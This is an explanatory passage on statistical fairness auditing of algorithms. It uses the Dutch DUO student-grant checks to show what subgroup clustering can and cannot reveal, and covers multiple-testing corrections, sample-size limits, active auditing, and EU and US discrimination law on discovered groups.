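The main analysis covers 2014, the last year students at every level could get the grant. DUO had records of 248,649 recipients. Holstege and colleagues left out 34,050 whose risk was unknown, usually because DUO had no address for their parents, and clustered the other 214,599 by education, age and distance. They used the high-risk label as the metric because DUO had checked only 3,179 students by hand, too few to compare the model's mistakes across the whole population.

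The program returned three clusters:

| Cluster | Students | High-risk | Typical members | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | University students, often 19–20 and far from home | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | Students in higher professional education, of all ages | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | Vocational students near home, more often 15–18 or 25–50 | 41% |

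The gaps persisted in the 42,920 held-out records, where the rule labelled 49% of cluster 3 high-risk, compared with 14% of everybody else. The test gave a p-value below 10^−16, but this adds little, because DUO's rule calculates its labels from education, age and distance, and the clusters differ in all three, so some gap between them was almost certain. With so many records, even the two-percentage-point difference between cluster 2 and everybody else was highly significant.

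The last column comes from Statistics Netherlands, and the program never used it. Four types of education, five age bands and eight distances make 160 combinations, and each combination falls entirely within one cluster. The agency had published the number of students with a non-European background in each combination, so the researchers could add up the figures for each cluster. The totals should be close to actual counts, apart from rounding and very small groups.

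The share of students with a non-European background is about four times as high in cluster 3 as in cluster 1, but cluster 3 is still a poor substitute for the group itself. By these percentages, about 14,400 of its members have a non-European background and 20,600 don't, and roughly two-thirds of all students with such a background are in the other two clusters. If everyone in a cluster had the same chance of a high-risk label, the rates would be 28% for students with a non-European background and 18% for the rest, a ratio of 1.5. The direct comparison with students of Dutch origin gave 2.0, even though it included students of unknown risk, who can't have a high-risk label and who disproportionately have a non-European background.

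In 2019, clustering again linked high-risk labels to a non-European background, but the link did not hold across all recipients. Most recipients were by then vocational students, and the program returned two clusters, with high-risk rates of 46% and 17%. An estimated 36% of students in the first and 14% in the second had a non-European background. Among all recipients, however, Algorithm Audit found that students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to be labelled high-risk. The difference probably comes from the 11,257 students whom the clustering left out because their risk was unknown. DUO is less likely to know the parents of refugees and other migrants, so many of these students had no recorded distance and no risk score. An auditor with only the clusters would have concluded that the rule disadvantaged students with a non-European background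 as a whole, when it mainly affected those born in the Netherlands to non-European parents.

### How much the clustering added

Journalists had exposed the discrimination two years before the paper appeared, and Holstege and colleagues knew which group they hoped to find when they chose the data and the metric. They describe the comparison with the national statistics as a validation of the method, but it is a fairly easy test to pass because the program searched the same three features that the scoring rule used.

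An auditor with DUO's scoring table could have learned more by reading it, because it is more precise than a cluster in which half the students are high-risk. The table shows that the rule gave a high-risk label to every student below university level who lived within 2 km of their parents, whatever their age, and to nobody who lived more than 20 km away.

The table also shows that, at any given distance, the rule gave students aged 25 to 50 fewer points than younger students, although their overrepresentation in cluster 3 suggests that it penalised them. Algorithm Audit found that age slightly favoured students with a non-European background, who were older on average. Education and distance worked strongly against them. In 2014, 63% of students on the most basic vocational courses had a non-European background, compared with 13% of university students.

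Linking "vocational students who live near their parents" to migration background was harder, and the researchers needed the national statistics to do it. Without them, an auditor could have interpreted the cluster in several ways. Amnesty International's briefing on the case, *Netherlands*, concludes that the system discriminated by economic and social situation as well as by race. The minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that type of education was not a justified criterion for the checks but that it isn't a protected ground under the Dutch equal treatment act. An auditor who stopped at the cluster might have reported an unfair rule about type of education and missed the discrimination for which the government later apologised.

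Clustering would be more useful with a model that is harder to read than DUO's table, such as a neural network with hundreds of features. It might also have helped with the later stage of DUO's process, where the disparity was largest. At that stage, staff considered how many people lived at an address and whether a student had registered with relatives. If an auditor had added those columns and used selection for a visit as the metric, the clusters might have shown which of these mattered. Holstege and colleagues didn't try this, and they present their tool as a starting point for human experts.

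### Groups the program would miss

The method depends on a link between the protected attribute and the recorded features. Suppose a fifth of students belong to a religious minority, in equal proportions across every type of education, age and distance. Staff recognise their surnames and visit 10% of them, compared with 2% of other students. Every cluster then has the same visiting rate,

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%,

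and the program finds nothing, although the minority is five times as likely to get a visit. More data would not help unless a new column, such as neighbourhood, happened to be related to religion.

Even when the link is strong, clustering cannot reveal differences inside a cluster. Weighting by estimated race has the same weakness. The program always puts students with the same education, age and distance in the same cluster, whatever their background. Most of the 5.5-fold gap in selection among high-risk students could lie inside clusters, where the three columns in the DUO analysis could not have revealed it.

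The minimum cluster size also limits which groups clustering can isolate. For 2014, Holstege and colleagues had the program select a minimum of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 students, based on how well each separated the clusters. A group of fewer than 5,000 students could not have its own cluster, even if the rule labelled every member high-risk. A smaller minimum would allow smaller clusters, but it would also mean more tests, a stricter Bonferroni correction and fewer held-out people in each cluster.

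A large group that is visible in the data can also be divided between clusters, because the program sorts people by overall similarity. If a table has ten columns about students' courses and one about distance from home, the courses will largely determine the clusters. A rule that penalised students only for living near home might then produce similar high-risk rates in every cluster. The bias scan would be more likely to find this group, because it checks which values of each column occur most often with the high-risk label.

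## When a discovered group is evidence of discrimination

Suppose a search of a lender's records finds a group with an unusually low approval rate. The auditor still has to establish whether the gap would also appear among new applicants, and whether it is wrong. Statistics can largely settle the first question, but the second depends on law and moral judgement, and its answer can differ between two groups with the same gap.

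### False alarms

When a model treats a group fairly, a test at the 5% level still reports a gap one time in 20. An auditor who tests 1,000 fairly treated groups will therefore get about 50 false alarms.

Most alarms can be false even when the model does mistreat some of the 1,000 groups. If it mistreats 20 of them and the test detects 80% of real gaps, the auditor gets 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones (5% of the other 980), so about three-quarters of the alarms are false.

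The Bonferroni correction would test each group at 0.005%, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5% at most but misses many real gaps. The less strict *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* limits the expected share of alarms that are false, say to 10%. Statisticians call this share the false discovery rate, but it is a share of groups, not of people as in the group metric of the same name. The auditor sorts the 1,000 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its position in the list × 0.10 / 1,000. The group with that p-value and all groups before it count as alarms. The cutoff for the 20th p-value, for example, is 0.002, while the Bonferroni cutoff at the same 10% would be 0.0001 for every group.

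### Why the worst gap is usually too large

Chance also inflates the size of the worst gap. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) simulates 5,000 people in 100 groups of 50, with a model that is right 80% of the time for every group, so the true gap is zero. But the accuracy measured in a group of 50 has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. The best and worst of 100 such figures typically lie about five standard deviations apart, so an auditor would see a gap of roughly 28 points.

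Lum and colleagues examined six ways to summarize differences between many groups, including the gap between the best and worst groups and the largest distance from the average. All six overstated the true differences. The overstatement grew when the same number of people was split evenly into more groups, so a model could look more unfair across 40 language groups than across 15 age groups, even if the true differences were the same.

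Their remedy is to measure the variance between groups and subtract the part that chance alone would produce. In the example, the measured variance averages 0.0032, and chance accounts for all of it. A confidence interval needs a second correction, because the usual method of resampling the data adds noise. In simulations with equally treated groups, the 95% intervals never contained the true value without this correction, but did more than 99% of the time with it.

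The correction also changed the result on real data. For a model trained on American census incomes, the ordinary method showed clear differences in true positive rates between races and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero. American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9% of the test data, or about 130 people, and only the high earners among them count towards a true positive rate. The model might still treat them badly, but there are too few records to establish it.

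### Does searching every group overfit?

Kearns and colleagues argue that Zhang and Neill try to audit all possible subgroups with their bias scan, which creates a severe multiple-testing problem and risks overfitting. Kearns and colleagues limit the VC dimension of their own groups, so they can prove that their results will hold for new people.

The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. The bias scan considers only groups that an auditor can define by listing feature values, which gives 923,521 groups for four features of five values each. Picking out every subset of 20 people would take 2^20 = 1,048,576 groups, so the scan's VC dimension is at most 19. The weighted-sum groups that Kearns and colleagues searched in their experiment with 18 protected attributes have a VC dimension of 19. The objection is stronger for tables with many features, because each extra five-value feature raises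 the scan's upper limit by about five, and the limit reaches 247 with 50 such features.

Zhang and Neill's bootstrap accounts for the number of groups searched when it tests whether the model is wrong for at least one group, but it doesn't correct the size of the gap for the group that the scan returns. Their held-out data are more useful for estimating that gap. In those data, the bias kept its direction but shrank.

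An auditor can make this check by searching for a group in one half of the records and measuring that group's gap in the other half. If the gap is 15 points in the first half and eight in the second, the auditor should report eight points. The auditor tests only one group in the second half, so that result needs no correction for the search. However, halving the data makes the smallest detectable gap about 40% larger.

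### Bounds that hold for every group at once

A different approach keeps all the data together and widens the margin of error to allow for the search. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, compute it as follows:

1. Draw people at random from the records, with replacement, to make a new dataset of the same size.
2. For every group, calculate how far the gap in the new dataset is from the gap in the original.
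3. Scale these differences by group size and record the largest.
4. Repeat this many times, and find the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed.

That value sets the margin for every group. Because it comes from the largest error across all groups, the auditor can pick the most alarming group from the whole list and still trust its bound. As in an ordinary confidence interval, the margin narrows with the square root of the group's size, but it widens much faster as groups shrink below a chosen minimum, such as 1% of the data. The method also accounts for overlap between groups. "Women" and "women under 25" share many members, so their errors tend to be correlated, and a Bonferroni correction would be needlessly strict.

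In simulations with 100 records, bounds meant to hold for every group at once 90% of the time did so only 84% of the time. With 1,600 records, they did so about 90% of the time.

Cherian and Candès flag groups that may need help using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which gives a weaker guarantee, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate of fairness. In the COMPAS records of 6,781 defendants, they looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate at least five points above average. The method flagged nearly every group of people under 25. Among Black defendants, it traced the disparity to the younger ones.

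They also checked how often a high-risk label was correct. Among defendants with that label, Black defendants were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants, with 90% confidence, which supports the company's side of the COMPAS dispute. But the label was wrong unusually often for women as a whole, for women under 25 and for white women under 25. Zhang and Neill's scan had also found a group of women whose risk their model overestimated, so two different methods point to a similar problem.

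Newer methods are designed to catch more real gaps without raising more false alarms. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulates 26 separate groups with about 38 people in each and reports that its method detects more true violations than an ordinary t-test, especially when the data are skewed.

### How many people a small subgroup needs

No correction can make up for too few people. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people an audit needs. For a gap in approval rates, it is

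*N* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*a*(1 − *a*)/*s* + *b*(1 − *b*)/(1 − *s*)] / (*a* − *b*)²,

where *s* is the subgroup's share of all applicants, *a* is its approval rate and *b* is everyone else's. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the gap, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *z*₂ is 0.84.

Suppose women under 25 are 2% of a lender's applicants, and the model approves 45% of them and 50% of everybody else. Detecting this five-point gap takes about 40,000 applicants:

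| What the auditor tests | Women under 25 | All applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates, for this group alone | 800 | 40,000 |
| False negative rates of 25% and 20%, if 60% of people repay | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Approval rates, for 1,000 groups with a Bonferroni correction | 2,400 | 121,000 |

An auditor who can choose which applicants to include needs far fewer records. About 1,560 women under 25 and 1,560 other applicants would be enough for the first test, so auditors have good reason to collect extra records on a group once a search suggests possible discrimination against it.

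Real subgroups are often too small for an audit to detect small gaps. In a hospital benchmark described in *KAISEN* (2026), half of the 78 groups had 308 patients or fewer, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. When rates are near 50%, a group of 308 is large enough to detect a gap of about eight percentage points from a much larger group, but with 30 people the gap must be about 26 points.

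A group can be too small for even the worst possible treatment to be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for each group. If a lender refuses half of all applicants, it will refuse all four members of a group of four by chance 6% of the time, so even that result is not significant at the 5% level. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 groups, a group would need at least 15 members, all of them refused, to reach significance. An auditor can therefore learn almost nothing about how the model treats a tiny group from a finding of "no significant disparity".

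### Saving queries once the group is known

Outside auditors often have plenty of test cases but have to pay for, or ask permission for, each answer from the model. In *active auditing*, they choose the cases that will reveal most about a particular gap.

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the auditor trains two stand-in models that agree with all the audited system's answers so far. One makes the gap between the groups as large as possible, and the other as small as possible. The auditor then queries the system on the cases where the two models disagree most, retrains the models and repeats until the largest and smallest possible gaps are close together.

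Hartmann and colleagues measured how much better a model ranks cases for one group than for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted the queries needed to bring the average error down to a target, and compared their method with *stratified sampling*, which draws cases at random from each group:

| Model | Target error | Active auditing | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
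| Hate speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing professions from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing professions from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row is the best case, and it came from a detector that the researchers had deliberately biased by training it on wrong labels. For the commercial model, the saving was about fivefold at the stricter target and small at the looser one.

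*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method that also protects the model's owner. Each query contains one person from every protected group, and the owner reveals only how the decisions differ. After 1,000 queries, the method's estimates were generally much closer to the truth than those from random sampling, although an auditor who reconstructed the whole model could reduce the error to nearly zero. One version also copes with dishonest owners. In one test on COMPAS data, an owner who tried to falsify answers with 40% probability raised the error only from 0.019 to 0.021.

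Both methods need the groups in advance, and Hartmann and colleagues' method also needs the true outcome for every case. The methods reduce the number of queries but not the work of collecting data. They would work best after a scan of old records has found a group, to check that group on a live system.

### What the law asks about a real gap

Once the gap is secure, its legal standing depends on who is in the group and why the model treats them differently. European and American law both cover neutral rules that harm a protected group, but they divide up the argument differently:

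| | EU indirect discrimination | US disparate impact, in employment |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant shows | A neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage | A particular practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin |
| How the other side can justify it | It has a legitimate aim, and the means are appropriate and necessary | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity |
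| Where alternatives matter | A milder way to reach the aim can show that the rule isn't necessary | The claimant can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt |

Neither system decides a case on a statistical gap alone. The following three groups, all found by searching a lender's records, would lead to very different arguments.

An audit might find that a lending model disadvantages Black women. Race and sex are both protected in lending under EU and American law. If the model uses either as an input, the lender may be discriminating directly, and a business reason is then much less likely to succeed as a defence. If it uses neither, the claimant has to identify the neutral rule that causes the disadvantage.

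A discrimination claim may fail because the group is defined by a combination of traits. In *Parris*, a 2016 case about age and sexual orientation, the EU's Court of Justice refused to find discrimination on two grounds combined when neither was enough alone. That reasoning could defeat a claim against a lending model that approves only Black men and white women, since its approval rates by race and by sex are equal. American courts have disagreed on the question, but a federal appeals court accepted in 1980 that treating Black men and white women fairly does not rule out discrimination against Black women.

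If the discovered group is residents of certain postcodes, the auditor has to show how the lender's rule affects an ethnic group, because postcode is not a protected characteristic. Suppose 20% of applicants live in those postcodes and 70% of them belong to an ethnic minority, compared with 30% of all applicants. The lender refuses 50% of applicants from those postcodes and 20% of the rest. If ethnicity makes no difference to refusal rates within each area, the lender refuses 34% of minority applicants and 23% of others. The 30-point gap between areas therefore produces an 11-point gap between ethnic groups. The ratio of their approval rates is 0.85, which would pass a four-fifths test.

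The lender would probably reply that the postcode predicts default. An auditor can test this defence by retraining the model without the postcode. If income and payment history predict repayment just as well, a lender in Europe will struggle to argue that the postcode is necessary, and a claimant in the United States can point to a less discriminatory alternative.

The Court of Justice dealt with a similar pattern in *CHEZ* (2015). To prevent tampering, a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters in a mainly Roma district at least six metres above the ground, where customers couldn't easily read them. The Court accepted the aim but told the national court to examine whether less burdensome measures would work. It also allowed a shopkeeper who wasn't Roma to bring the claim, so in Europe a white resident of the postcode might be able to complain too.

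In Zhang and Neill's credit data, the model overestimated the risk of a group of people with several late payments by 11 percentage points. Discrimination law doesn't protect late payers as such. A claimant would first have to show that the group contains a disproportionate number of, say, Black borrowers. The lender would then have a strong defence, because late payments are highly relevant to credit risk.

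But that defence covers only the use of late payments. Overestimating the risk serves no business purpose, and the lender could correct the error and still use late payments. If the group did correlate with race, a claim would be more likely to succeed if it challenged the error rather than the use of late payments.

### The US federal position in late 2026

American lenders now face less risk from federal agencies over the postcode rule. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes to implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had long banned lending practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. In June 2026, *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings* (Lee, 2026) still described a revision as upcoming. The bureau has since removed the ban.

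The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October to restore it, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from one of the legal organisations representing them. Theirs is the second lawsuit against the change, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. The Justice Department's opinion against the hiring guidelines suggests a similar retreat from disparate impact in employment.

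These changes don't make every such rule lawful. A lender that chose postcodes to avoid Black borrowers would still be discriminating intentionally. For mortgages, the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and private plaintiffs can bring them without an agency's help. State law may also apply. But for an ordinary car loan or credit card, an audit that finds an unjustified racial gap currently gives a claimant little basis for a federal claim without evidence of intent, unless the courts restore the old rule.

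### Can a model wrong a group that no law protects?

The legal list of protected groups doesn't settle whether discrimination against other groups is wrong. Legislators have extended the list to age, disability and sexual orientation, among others, and people in those groups presumably had grounds for complaint before the law changed.

One argument for recognising new groups is that being misjudged harms a person in the same way whichever group they belong to. A late payer who would have repaid is refused a loan, just as a woman is when a model underrates her because of her sex. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) that algorithms can sort people by traits such as owning a dog or browsing in a certain way, and that people can't change these traits because they don't know they matter. For the person refused, such a trait is much like one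 fixed at birth.

Wrongful refusals do more harm when lenders share software. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of creditworthy people in some group. If their mistakes are independent, only about one in 3,000 of those people is refused by all five. If all five use the same model, one in five is. Members of a group that nobody has named could then be refused credit almost everywhere.

The main objection is that this would make nearly every model unjust, since a wide enough search will always find some group that fares worse. Many philosophers therefore tie discrimination to groups that matter across much of social life, which Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen calls *socially salient* groups in *Born Free and Equal?* (2013). A Black applicant refused a loan may meet similar treatment from employers, landlords and the police, and the disadvantages add up. People who scored 3 or 6 on a risk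 test don't share that experience.

The argument from salience is a good reason to worry more about race than about dog ownership. It is less convincing for groups such as the vocational students in the Dutch grant checks, whose type of education was not a protected ground but who often came from poorer or migrant families. It also explains why unequal treatment of some groups is especially bad, but doesn't explain why a lender may leave a known error uncorrected for everyone else. Late payers can reasonably ask for an accurate estimate of their risk, even if they have no claim to the same approval rate as people who pay on time.

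Better measurement won't resolve the disagreement. Lum and colleagues write that their figures can't show whether a disparity is acceptable or whether the auditor compared the right groups. An auditor who reports a discovered group should therefore give the gap measured in new data and the rule that seems to cause it, so that a court, a regulator or the lender can judge whether the gap is justified.
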